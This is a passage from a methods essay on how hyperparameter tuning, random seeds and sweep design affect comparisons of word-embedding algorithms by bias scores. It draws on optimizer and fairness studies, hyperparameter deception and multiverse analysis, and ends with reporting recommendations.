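| Optional features off | 0.553 | 0.612 | 0.585 | 0.532 |
| word2vec's defaults, apart from the window | 0.609 | 0.629 | 0.608 | 0.536 |
| Tuned | 0.611 | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.573 |

For the last row, they chose each method's settings on one half of a test and scored it on the other half, then swapped the halves. Choosing the settings on the whole test would have raised the scores by only about one point (0.01), so the gains from tuning did not come mainly from overfitting.

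Baroni and colleagues compared word2vec at its recommended settings with count-based methods that lacked the same features. In the equivalent comparison in the table, SGNS scores 0.608 and PPMI 0.553, a lead of 5.5 points for SGNS. The traditional version of SVD they also used scores 0.551 here, 5.7 points below SGNS. After tuning, SGNS leads PPMI by 1.9 points and trails SVD by 0.3. On these tests, settings account for about two thirds of SGNS's original lead over PPMI and all of its lead over SVD. A later paper, *Dirichlet-Smoothed Word Embeddings for Low-Resource Settings* (2020), reports that count-based vectors with tuned smoothing scored above SGNS on all five of its English similarity tests.

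Tuning did not remove every difference. On a set of grammatical analogies, tuned SGNS answered 64.4% correctly, PPMI 53.5% and SVD 46.8%.

### SGNS against GloVe

The comparison between SGNS and GloVe is more relevant to bias. Pennington and colleagues had found GloVe more accurate, but Levy and colleagues found SGNS ahead on every test after tuning. On the grammatical analogies, GloVe led by 55.9% to 54.6% at word2vec's defaults, but SGNS led by 64.4% to 59.1% once both were tuned. On the other analogy test, the two were effectively tied, with best tuned scores of 71.4% for SGNS and 71.2% for GloVe, a difference of about 40 questions out of 19,258.

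GloVe also had less room to improve. It had 24 configurations to choose from, compared with 144 for SGNS, and Levy and colleagues kept its default weighting of word pairs, its 50 iterations and word2vec's way of drawing windows. One of GloVe's published scores must be wrong, because its best possible score is lower than its score after ordinary tuning. With a window of two, they report these as 59.6% and 66.6% on the larger analogy test.

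Giving two algorithms identical settings would not have made the comparison fair either. On the larger analogy test, using more than one negative sample raised the best SGNS score by 3.3 points, while the equivalent change lowered the best SVD score by 13.9 points.

The best settings also depend on the test. Adding context vectors to word vectors raised GloVe's best score by 4.7 points on ratings of topical relatedness and lowered it by 8.9 on grammatical analogies. Summed vectors also reflect which words occur near each other, so someone who tuned GloVe on relatedness would measure a somewhat different kind of association from someone who tuned it on grammar.

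Levy and colleagues show that an accuracy ranking of algorithms at default settings can be wrong. They didn't measure bias, so their results don't show how much tuning would change bias scores. They also didn't vary the dimension or the number of GloVe iterations.

### Parallels in optimizers and fair classifiers

Rankings in other parts of machine learning have been just as fragile, including rankings of optimizers, the procedures that adjust a neural network's weights during training. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) re-examined two studies in which Adam, a popular optimizer, had done worse than simpler ones. This was odd because a well-tuned Adam should never do worse than momentum, one of those simpler optimizers. Adam has a setting called ε, and when ε is very large, Adam behaves almost exactly like momentum.

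The earlier studies had left ε at its default. Choi and colleagues reproduced the earlier rankings with the same limited tuning. When they also tuned the remaining settings, all four optimizers reached nearly the same error in one comparison, and Adam moved from behind momentum to ahead of it in the other. The best value of ε varied by ten orders of magnitude across four tasks, so no single default could have suited them all.

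Choi and colleagues suggest treating Adam with the default ε and Adam with a tuned ε as two different optimizers. It would be sensible to treat embeddings the same way, so a bias score for GloVe with a window of 15 and 15 iterations would not count as a score for GloVe with settings chosen for the corpus. The parallel is limited, though, because no setting turns GloVe into SGNS. Theory therefore does not predict which should perform better after tuning, and Choi and colleagues found no consistent order among optimizers that could not reproduce each other by changing their settings.

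In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) studied how to make a classifier's error rates more equal between racial groups, a problem closer to bias. They trained 11,000 models, giving each algorithm 50 random configurations on each dataset. They argue that earlier comparisons were flawed because the methods were built on underlying models of different quality and the models being compared equalised error rates to different degrees.

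Cruz and Hardt corrected for both. They took the most accurate model for each dataset and changed only its acceptance threshold for each group. At every level of inequality between groups, this adjustment matched or beat all the more elaborate methods, within the margin of error. Their data were tables of census and health records, so the result may not hold for text.

Their approach would help with embeddings, because a bias score is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the vectors are. A ranking by bias alone would make the failed word2vec baseline that Spliethöver and colleagues trained look fair.

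### Defaults when bias has no correct answer

Levy and colleagues could tune hyperparameters to match human ratings. Valentini and colleagues had no such target for gender bias, so they kept the default settings, as most social scientists who use embeddings do.

The lack of a correct answer is a good reason not to call one setting more accurate than another at measuring bias, but it is a weaker reason to prefer defaults. Somebody chose the defaults, usually for accuracy, and Levy and colleagues point out that the designers of embedding algorithms had already tuned many of them to some extent. Comparing algorithms at their defaults therefore compares settings that other people have tuned, with unequal effort and for a purpose other than measuring bias.

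It also isn't always clear what the defaults are. Valentini and colleagues gave both algorithms a window of 10 and ran GloVe for 100 iterations. Du and colleagues also describe their settings as defaults, but they ran GloVe with a window of 15 for 15 iterations.

Anyone who decides to tune needs a target. Four are available, and they would lead to different settings.

### Word similarity or embedding error

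Researchers most often tune for agreement with human similarity ratings. These tests take little compute and are not directly about gender or race, so a researcher can choose the settings without looking at the bias scores. Other researchers reuse settings chosen this way. For example, *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (2016) measures how word meanings shift over time using the settings that Levy and colleagues recommend.

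Yin and Shen (2018), in *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding*, propose a target that needs no human ratings. Imagine that we knew the true association between every pair of words, free of the noise in a finite corpus, and calculated ideal vectors u from it. The error of a trained set of vectors v is then

error = √ Σ (vᵢ · vⱼ − uᵢ · uⱼ)², summed over all pairs of words i and j

Rotating all the vectors does not change the formula's value, because it uses only dot products. Nobody has the ideal vectors, so Yin and Shen estimate the noise by splitting the corpus in two and comparing the counts from each half. They then simulate the error for each number of dimensions. With too few dimensions the vectors lose real associations, and with too many they fit noise, so the error is lowest somewhere in between.

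They applied this to Text8, a small benchmark corpus, and compared the result with the dimensions that did best on two similarity tests and one analogy test.

| | Skip-gram | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension with the lowest estimated error | 129 | 719 |
| Dimensions within 5% of the lowest error | 67 to 218 | 290 to 1,286 |
| Best on WordSim353 (similarity) | 56 | 220 |
| Best on MTurk771 (similarity) | 102 | 860 |
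| Best on analogies | 220 | 560 |

Tuning by this method would give GloVe more than five times as many dimensions as skip-gram. Since direct bias falls with dimension, this difference alone could decide which algorithm looks less biased. Random directions would produce a direct bias of about 0.070 in skip-gram's 129 dimensions and 0.030 in GloVe's 719, so GloVe would score less than half as high even if neither set of vectors contained any gender information. A researcher who tunes the dimension must therefore compare each score with control words from the same vectors. Another option is to use one dimension that is reasonable for both algorithms. On Text8, any dimension from 160 to 269 keeps each algorithm's error within 10% of its lowest.

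Accuracy also changes slowly around its peak, so many settings are reasonable choices. Even at 10,000 dimensions, skip-gram kept 80% to 90% of its best performance on the tests. Between 67 and 218 dimensions, its estimated error stays within 5% of the minimum, but the direct bias expected by chance drops from 0.097 to 0.054. Two researchers could therefore both tune carefully and still report quite different bias scores. Stability between runs could help decide between some of these settings. Borah and colleagues recommend about 300 dimensions for this reason, though consistent vectors are not necessarily better at measuring bias.

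The estimated error also depends on how well theory describes real training. Yin and Shen treat skip-gram as if it compressed a table of PMI values, which it does only approximately. *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings* (2026) cites earlier measurements of how far skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS) falls short of its theoretical optimum. With five negative samples, the shortfall was 39.3% at 100 dimensions, 36.0% at 500 and 7.1% at 1,000. Yin and Shen's estimate may therefore be least reliable at the dimensions they recommend for skip-gram.

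A more serious objection is that similarity tests hardly constrain bias scores, as the whitening experiment by Ono and colleagues showed. The tests are good at detecting failed vectors, so any bias comparison should require a minimum score on them, but they are much less useful for choosing among vectors that pass.

### Agreement with outside statistics

If bias in text reflects conditions in society, one could choose the settings whose bias scores best match social statistics. Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019), in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, used this criterion to choose an algorithm. They trained separate vectors on 2018 tweets from each of the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. For each region they measured how far a themed set of words leaned towards female or male words, and compared the scores with statistics on gender gaps.

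The table gives the share of variation between regions that the bias scores explain. A minus sign means the statistic falls as the words lean more female.

| Statistic | Word set | Skip-gram | CBOW | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's pay relative to men's | Threat | −0.61 | −0.37 | −0.30 | −0.38 |
| Women's share of state legislators | Crime | −0.49 | −0.33 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| Women's share of mathematics and computing degrees | Science and technology | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

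Friedman and colleagues chose skip-gram for the rest of their work because it did best. They ran every algorithm with a window of 10 and 200 dimensions and tuned none of them, so GloVe or CBOW might have done as well under other settings. GloVe already matched skip-gram on degrees.

The test probably favoured skip-gram as well, because the three word sets are the ones with the strongest link to each statistic in the study's own skip-gram results. Friedman and colleagues also let the program drop words from each set to improve the match, and in this comparison it could use every region to decide which words to drop. In their main analysis, where it used only a fifth of the regions at a time, the figure for skip-gram and pay was −0.51 instead of −0.61. Some of the fit therefore comes from choosing words with the same regions used to measure the fit. Selection doesn't explain all of it, because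 none of the four random word sets in the main US analysis explained more than 8% of the variation in any statistic.

Outside statistics are an attractive target for tuning because they come from the world rather than from other vectors. But a high correlation can have the wrong cause, such as the frequency of names in the study by van Loon and colleagues. Tuning for the highest correlation in those data could have selected the settings most sensitive to word frequency. It was similarly hard to know what the right answer should be in the news study by Spliethöver and colleagues, which checked bias scores against findings from psychology.

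We also don't know how high the correlation should be. The pay gap depends on industries and laws as well as attitudes, so even a perfect measure of bias in tweets would not correlate perfectly with it. A researcher who tunes on the pay gap also can't then cite agreement with it as evidence that the scores are valid. Validating them would require a different statistic or regions left out of the tuning.

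### Bias in a downstream task

A company that builds word vectors into a product cares about how the product treats people, so it could choose the settings that produce the smallest difference in performance between groups. If WEAT scores predicted such differences, the company could use the scores instead of measuring the differences directly, with less work.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether bias measured in word vectors correlates with bias in the systems that use them. They trained skip-gram and fastText vectors and used them in systems for coreference resolution, which works out whom a pronoun refers to, and for detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. They raised and lowered the bias of the vectors, either by removing sentences from the training text or by moving the finished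 vectors, and retrained the systems each time.

WEAT scores had no reliable relation to the systems' bias. The clearest link was in coreference, where the correlation was moderate and positive for skip-gram but not significant for fastText. For English hate speech there was no overall link, and the correlation with recall (the share of hateful tweets that a system catches) was positive for one of the two ways of altering bias and negative for the other. In Spanish, some correlations were negative.

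Before any alteration, the two algorithms already had gender gaps in opposite directions for precision on English hate speech. Precision is the share of flagged tweets that really are hateful. With fastText vectors, it was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women. With skip-gram, it was 4 points lower, so skip-gram had the smaller gap. The gap in recall was 6 points for both.

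Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did not vary the dimension, window or number of epochs, so they did not test whether tuning those settings on WEAT would improve a product, but their results give little reason to expect that it would. A company would do better to measure the gap between groups in its own system and also require a minimum accuracy, because a system that flagged every tweet as hateful would have perfect recall for both groups and therefore no recall gap.

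This target makes sense for a product, but its results apply only to the system tested. A setting that narrows the gap in hate speech detection may widen it in coreference resolution, and part of the gap may come from the classifier's own training data. The target is also of little use to a historian or sociologist who has no product and wants to describe a corpus. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still consider WEAT a good descriptive measure for that purpose.

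### The lowest bias score

Many ways of lowering a bias score leave the associations in place or ruin the vectors, so choosing the settings with the lowest score doesn't necessarily compare each algorithm at its fairest, even though low bias is a developer's goal. A search for the lowest direct bias will tend to choose the largest dimension available. A search for the lowest WEAT score could choose undertrained vectors, because words that have barely moved from their random starting points have associations near zero on average.

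Choosing the configuration with the lowest score also selects for chance variation. Suppose that neither algorithm is biased, so every configuration has an expected score of zero, and that scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.10. The lowest of 24 independent scores will be about −0.19 on average, and the lowest of 144 about −0.26. Levy and colleagues had 24 configurations for GloVe and 144 for SGNS, so SGNS would appear less biased only because more configurations were tried. Choosing the score closest to zero instead would hide a real association whenever one unusual run happened to score near zero.

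A minimum accuracy would exclude the ruined vectors, but not the settings that only shrink the score, because accuracy changes little with dimension. A developer who wants to minimise bias should tune to minimise the gap in the finished system, and confirm the chosen settings with new seeds. A researcher who wants to know how biased a text is should not tune for the lowest score, because that assumes the true answer is as small as possible.

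### Claims that each comparison supports

Tuning is necessary to learn which algorithm does better when used well. The neural methods' lead over SVD disappeared once both had suitable settings, and an apparent lead on bias could disappear too. A fair tuned comparison tries a similar number of settings for each algorithm but gives each its own range of values. Choi and colleagues also checked that the best value of each setting was not at the edge of the range they searched, because a better value might then lie outside that range.

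Default settings are defensible if the question is what people get in practice. Someone who checks the software that a newsroom or a social scientist uses has no reason to tune it first, because the users didn't. *How much progress have we made in neural network training?* (2020) makes a related objection to optimizer comparisons such as the one by Choi and colleagues. It argues that judging optimizers by random searches over their settings can exaggerate the role of tuning and give an impractical picture of how they perform. A study of embeddings could have the same problem if it chose settings that no ordinary user would find.

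But a claim about what happens "in practice" has to be about particular users. Friedman and colleagues used 200 dimensions and a window of 10, and the 2016 study of semantic change used the settings that Levy and colleagues recommend. A study of defaults should name the software and list the settings, so that readers can tell whether the results apply to them.

In the table, A and B are two algorithms and A has the higher bias score.

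| Comparison | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| One set of vectors per algorithm, at defaults | This set of A's vectors scores higher than this set of B's |
| Several seeds per algorithm, at listed defaults | People who use these defaults on this corpus will tend to get higher scores from A |
| Several seeds, with the same nominal settings for both | A scores higher at these settings, which may suit one algorithm better |
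| Each algorithm tuned for word similarity, then several seeds | A scores higher among users who choose settings for word similarity |
| Each algorithm tuned to match an outside statistic | A scores higher when both fit that statistic as well as they can |
| Each algorithm tuned on a downstream task, with bias measured there | B is the fairer choice for that system |

Du and colleagues can describe how consistent the scores of SGNS and GloVe are at the defaults they list, which is how they present their results. Lauscher and Glavaš can say only that the particular vectors they scored differ, because they list no settings and apparently used one set of vectors per algorithm. To support their advice to choose an algorithm carefully for fairness, they would need at least a tuned comparison, preferably one that measures bias in the system where the vectors will be used.

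## What a sweep of settings can and cannot establish

Researchers sweep settings to show that a result does not depend on the ones they happened to choose. How much a sweep can show depends on its design, and the five sweeps most relevant to bias scores differ widely in design.

| Study | Settings varied | Algorithms retrained | Runs per configuration | Design | Quantity measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
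| Mirzaev and colleagues | Dimension | Skip-gram | No repeats reported | One setting only | Direct bias; order of professions |
| Rai and Awekar | Dimension | CBOW, fastText | One | One setting only | WEAT effect size |
| Borah and colleagues | Dimension, epochs, window | CBOW, GloVe, fastText | Five | One at a time | Shared nearest neighbours |
| Du and colleagues, appendix | Dimension, iterations | SGNS | Not stated (32 in the main study) | One at a time | Reliability of gender scores |
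| Valentini, Sosa and colleagues | Window, context vectors, smoothing, negative samples | SGNS, GloVe, fastText | No repeats reported | Full grid | Word similarity by frequency, in shuffled text |

To test whether a ranking of algorithms by bias holds across settings, a researcher would have to score bias in at least two algorithms, vary several settings together and repeat each configuration with different seeds. None of the five sweeps meets all these conditions. Rai and Awekar score bias in two algorithms but vary only the dimension and train each model once. Borah and colleagues repeat their runs but run WEAT separately from the sweep, so their results don't show how bias scores respond to the settings.

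### Reversals and stable results

A robust ranking holds at every reasonable setting, so one genuine reversal is enough to refute a claim of robustness. Twitter and Wikipedia swapped places on direct bias when the dimension changed. If that swap was more than noise, the ranking of corpora by direct bias depends on the dimension.

Stable results are weaker evidence because they cover only the values tried. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues found the frequency effect in all 78 configurations they tried, but they kept the dimension at 300, so someone who uses 100 has to assume that the effect appears there too. Random sampling would allow a more precise claim. If an effect appears in all of 78 configurations drawn at random from a stated range, we can be 95% confident that it is missing from fewer than 4% of the configurations in that range. This calculation doesn't apply to a grid of hand-picked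 values.

A sweep of one algorithm, such as the one by Du and colleagues, cannot test a ranking at all.

A result can also be stable and wrong. The frequency effect appeared in every configuration although it is an artefact, and a gender score that contained the same artefact would also be stable. Short word lists cause a similar problem, because a sweep that scores the same words at every setting does not reduce the uncertainty that Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak measured. Checking what a score measures requires other evidence, such as control words or shuffled text.

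### Two settings that interact

Suppose algorithms A and B have the following effect sizes on a WEAT test, averaged over enough seeds that noise is negligible. The figures are invented.

| Configuration | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Fewer dimensions | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.08 |
| Wider window | 1.12 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Fewer dimensions and wider window | 0.80 | 1.05 | −0.25 |

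B scores 0.25 higher than A when both settings are changed together, but a researcher who changes one setting at a time never trains that configuration. The researcher trains only the first three, finds A ahead in each, and wrongly concludes that A is the more biased algorithm at every combination of these settings.

The researcher has assumed that the effects of the two settings add up. Fewer dimensions lower A's score by 0.10 and a wider window lowers it by 0.08, so together they should lower it to 1.02. The actual score is 0.80. The 0.22 difference is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one setting depends on the value of the other. B scores 1.05, while addition would predict 1.00. If the effects did add up, A would still lead by 0.02.

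Settings also interact in real embeddings, as Spirling and Rodriguez observed with window size and dimension in GloVe. Only designs that vary settings together can detect such interactions, and these designs take a lot of computation. With five settings and three values each, a full grid needs 243 configurations, while a one-at-a-time sweep needs 11.

The analysis of a full grid can still miss interactions. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues used a regression to predict the size of the frequency effect from the settings, and no setting had a significant influence when they measured similarity by cosine. But the regression had no interaction terms, which amounts to assuming that each setting acts the same way in every algorithm. A window size that strengthened the effect in SGNS and weakened it in fastText could have shown no influence. The regression also used 156 observations for 78 configurations,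 which the paper does not explain. If the other 78 are the control values, which barely vary, the regression understates the influence of every setting.

*Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) gives an artificial example in which a regression without interactions misleads. Three choices, each with two options, affect a model's accuracy. Switching either of the first two raises or lowers accuracy by 5 points, depending on how the other is set. Switching the third always changes it by 4 points. The regression gives the first two choices an importance of zero, because the rises and falls cancel, and makes the third look the most important.

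Their alternative, called DECIDE, compares configurations directly. For each choice i, it takes every combination b of the other choices, measures how much the result f spreads as i changes, and then summarises the spreads:

importance(i) = summary over all b of [spread of f(j, b) over the options j]

In the invented example, reducing the dimension changes the gap between A and B by 0.12 at the default window and by 0.39 at the wider one. A one-at-a-time sweep measures only the 0.12 change because it keeps the window at its default while varying the dimension.

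If we measure spread by the variance and summarize it with the mean, the interaction between dimension and window accounts for only 15% of the variation in the gap, and their separate effects account for the rest. The interaction then looks minor, even though it is what the one-at-a-time sweep missed. Rewolinski and colleagues suggest using the range and the maximum for questions about the worst case, and these suit the question of whether a ranking can reverse.

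They also have a rule for choices that exist in only part of a grid, which is to calculate the importance of such a choice only where it applies and to report what share of the grid that is. This is useful because GloVe has no negative samples. In the frequency study, negative samples would apply to 72 of 78 configurations.

### How many seeds a gap of 0.10 needs

Noise from the random seed can hide a reversal or create one. Borah and colleagues published the highest and lowest WEAT scores from three seeds, which roughly indicate the size of this noise. For three draws from a normal distribution, the range averages 1.69 standard deviations. Across their eight tests, this implies a typical standard deviation of about 0.01 for fastText, 0.05 for GloVe and 0.07 for CBOW. Some tests were noisier, such as the one for mathematics and the arts, where CBOW's scores ran from 0.25 to 0.49, which implies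 a standard deviation of about 0.14.

If A and B each have a standard deviation of 0.10 and A truly leads by 0.10, B will come out ahead 24% of the time when the researcher trains each algorithm once. In the invented example, A truly leads in the first three configurations, but with the same standard deviation, a one-at-a-time sweep with a single run of each algorithm per configuration would still show at least one reversal 45% of the time. A reversal between single runs is therefore not enough to refute a claim of robustness.

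The number of runs that each algorithm needs is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / gap)²

where s is the standard deviation between seeds, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists. The table includes a small correction for estimating s from the same runs.

| Standard deviation between seeds | Runs of each algorithm to detect a gap of 0.10 |
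|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 17 |
| 0.15 | 37 |
| 0.20 | 64 |

Running both algorithms 17 times in each of the four configurations brings the invented comparison to 136 training runs. That is practical for word embeddings. Du and colleagues report that training their 192 sets of vectors took about 500 hours of processor time, or 2.6 hours per set. At that rate, 136 runs would take about 350 hours.

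Configurations with smaller gaps between the algorithms' scores need more runs. At a standard deviation of 0.10, detecting the gap of 0.20 at the default settings takes 6 runs of each algorithm, while detecting the gap of 0.08 with fewer dimensions takes 26. A researcher could start with a few seeds for every configuration and add more where the scores are close, but would have to fix the rule for adding them in advance, because stopping as soon as a difference becomes significant produces too many false positives.

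### Opposite conclusions from two searches

Running more seeds doesn't help if the result depends on the range of settings searched. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, call this problem hyperparameter deception. They repeated a comparison of optimizers on an image classifier and, like Choi and colleagues, found that Adam did worse only when the search left its ε at the default value. Statistical significance tests did not reveal this dependence, because they measure only the noise within a search.

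To define the problem, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon who wants to mislead us. The demon may choose the search ranges and the seeds, run as many searches as fit into a time t, and delete any results before showing us the rest. A way of drawing conclusions is safe if, for every claim p,

not (the demon can make us conclude p within time t, and the demon can make us conclude not-p within time t)

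Someone who simply reads off the higher score can draw the wrong conclusion. In the invented example, the demon could show only the first three configurations to make A look more biased, or only the fourth to make B look more biased. The demon represents the worst case, but an honest researcher who happens to pick a narrow range can produce the same result.

Cooper and colleagues prove that a safe rule always exists. It accepts p only if the results support p and the demon could not have produced results supporting not-p within time t. The demon can't then lead us to both conclusions, because if we accept p, it could not have produced the results needed to accept not-p. However, a researcher usually cannot check what the demon could have produced.

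They therefore propose a practical version based on random search. The researcher draws many configurations at random, splits them into R groups of K, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. This comes with a guarantee, provided that the allowed searches do not differ too much from one another:

R ≥ √(t × e^(γK) / K)

Here γ limits how much more likely a configuration can be under one allowed search than under another. The required number of groups grows only with the square root of the demon's time, but exponentially with γK. Suppose the demon has time for 1,000 trials and each group contains 10. If γ is 0.1, a configuration can be at most about 10% more likely under one search than under another, and 17 groups are enough. If it can be twice as likely, the researcher needs 320 groups, or 3,200 trials, which is more than the demon has time for. Researchers who disagree about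 which settings are reasonable would probably differ by more than a factor of two, so the formal guarantee is of limited use to them.

Cooper and colleagues relaxed the rule in their own test. They ran 200 random configurations per optimizer, drew 10,000 small subsamples of the results, and recorded each subsample's majority verdict on whether plain gradient descent outperformed Adam. The verdict was no in 78.8% of the subsamples and yes in 21.3%. That is enough agreement for a reader who requires 75% to conclude that gradient descent does not outperform Adam, but not for one who requires 80%.

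The option of concluding nothing would be valuable in bias research, where many of the gaps between algorithms are small. The defence protects against contradictory conclusions but does not guarantee that the accepted one is true, and it still depends on the search range. Cooper and colleagues recommend a range wide enough to include values at which performance begins to fall. A bias score has no correct direction, so embedding studies would have to look for that fall in another measure, such as agreement with human ratings of word similarity.

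### Multiverse analysis

Psychologists developed a related method, multiverse analysis, for studies in which many defensible choices could have led to different results. The researcher lists the choices, repeats the analysis for every reasonable combination, called a universe, and reports all the results. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) recommends doing this with hyperparameters. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) applied the method to optimizers and found that claims about which optimizer is better depend heavily on the learning rate.

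*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) is the largest example concerned with fairness. They trained classifiers to predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance, and varied nine design choices to produce 61,440 combinations, or "universes". The choices included which columns to leave out, how to group ages and incomes, and which of four algorithms to use. Their fairness measure is the largest gap between any two racial groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate, so 0 means equal rates and 1 is the worst possible score.

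The scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. How the researchers balanced the split between training and test data accounted for 37.5% of the variance. The cutoff for a positive prediction accounted for 8.1% on its own, and its interaction with the split accounted for another 31.3%. The cutoff that gave the least fair models with one kind of split gave the fairest ones, on average, with all the others. A study that varied the cutoff with only one kind of split would therefore have produced the wrong advice for anyone who split the data differently.

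The full range from 0 to 1 probably overstates how much the design matters. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, and in a group with one insured member the true positive rate can only be 0 or 1. A model that predicts no insurance for anyone also has equal error rates in every group, which gives it a perfect fairness score. The least accurate models in the grid found no insured people. A multiverse of embeddings would need to set a minimum accuracy for its models for the same reason.

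Simson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five seeds and obtained similar results. They also found that a full grid is often unnecessary. Their estimates of each choice's importance from a random 1% of the universes, about 600, correlated at 0.996 with those from the full grid. The rank correlation was only 0.53, so a small sample identifies the few choices that matter most but does not reliably rank the minor ones.

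In a second experiment, Simson and colleagues kept the trained models fixed and evaluated each one in 28 ways, which differed in how they grouped races and which people they included. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model scored 0.638 under the original evaluation and a perfect 0 under another. They call picking the flattering evaluation "fairness hacking".

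This kind of multiverse would take little computation for word embeddings because it requires no retraining. A researcher with 24 trained sets of vectors could score each set with every combination of three formulas and ten word lists, producing 720 results. Du and colleagues found low agreement between three scoring rules, so the choice of formula might matter more than window size. The four algorithms in the health insurance study ran at their default hyperparameters, so no multiverse discussed here varies both training settings and the scoring of bias.

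Researchers in other fields have taken up the method more recently. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) applies it to studies that mine software repositories. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) re-examined three published social science studies. The first had found that news outlets in countries that trade more with China write more about it. All 144 combinations of choices gave estimates in that direction, but some of the 95% intervals included zero, so counting only the direction would have made the finding look more certain than it is.

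Linde and colleagues also point out that choosing which alternatives to include gives researchers one more way to influence the result. They advise registering the list of alternatives before running the analysis and reporting any combinations for which the software failed.

### What to report

To judge a ranking of algorithms, readers need to know what the researcher tried. The table's last column shows what a report on the invented comparison would contain.

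| Item | What to state | Invented comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | Every setting and its values, the reason for the limits, and the settings left fixed | Two dimensions and two windows; all other settings at their defaults |
| Budget | Configurations and training runs for each algorithm | 4 configurations and 68 runs each |
| Seeds | Runs per configuration and the standard deviation between them | 17 runs, standard deviation 0.10 |
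| Exclusions | Runs that failed or fell below a minimum accuracy | None |
| Ranking | Share of configurations in which each algorithm leads, and which ones are too close to call | A leads in 3 of 4, narrowly in one |

The number of configurations tried for each algorithm matters because an algorithm with more configurations has more chances to produce an extreme score. Readers can use the standard deviation between seeds to judge whether a gap is larger than the noise. Mirzaev and colleagues already asked for full settings with any published direct bias score, and these are even more necessary when comparing algorithms.

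The share of configurations in which a ranking holds depends on how many values the researcher tried in each region. If the researcher adds two more low dimensions that behave exactly like the first, A leads in 5 of 8 configurations, and the share falls from 75% to 63% although neither algorithm has changed. The share is easier to interpret if the researcher draws configurations at random from stated ranges, because it then estimates how often the ranking holds across those ranges. If A leads in 45 of 60 random configurations, the true share is probably between about 64% and 86%. Search methods that concentrate on promising configurations are unsuitable for this because, as Simson and colleagues warn, they do not produce a representative sample.

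Algorithms with different settings cannot share a configuration, so they cannot always be compared at matched settings. One solution is to compare every configuration of one algorithm with every configuration of the other. In the invented example this gives 16 pairs, and A scores higher in 12 of them. That share is the chance that A scores higher when two users choose their settings independently from the ranges searched. The frequency study's 36 configurations of SGNS and 6 of GloVe would give 216 pairs.

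The report should also identify the settings where the ranking fails. A statement such as "A scores higher unless the vectors are short and the window is wide" lets users check whether the result applies to their own vectors, and other researchers can test it. Users can't make that check if they are told only that A leads in 75% of configurations.
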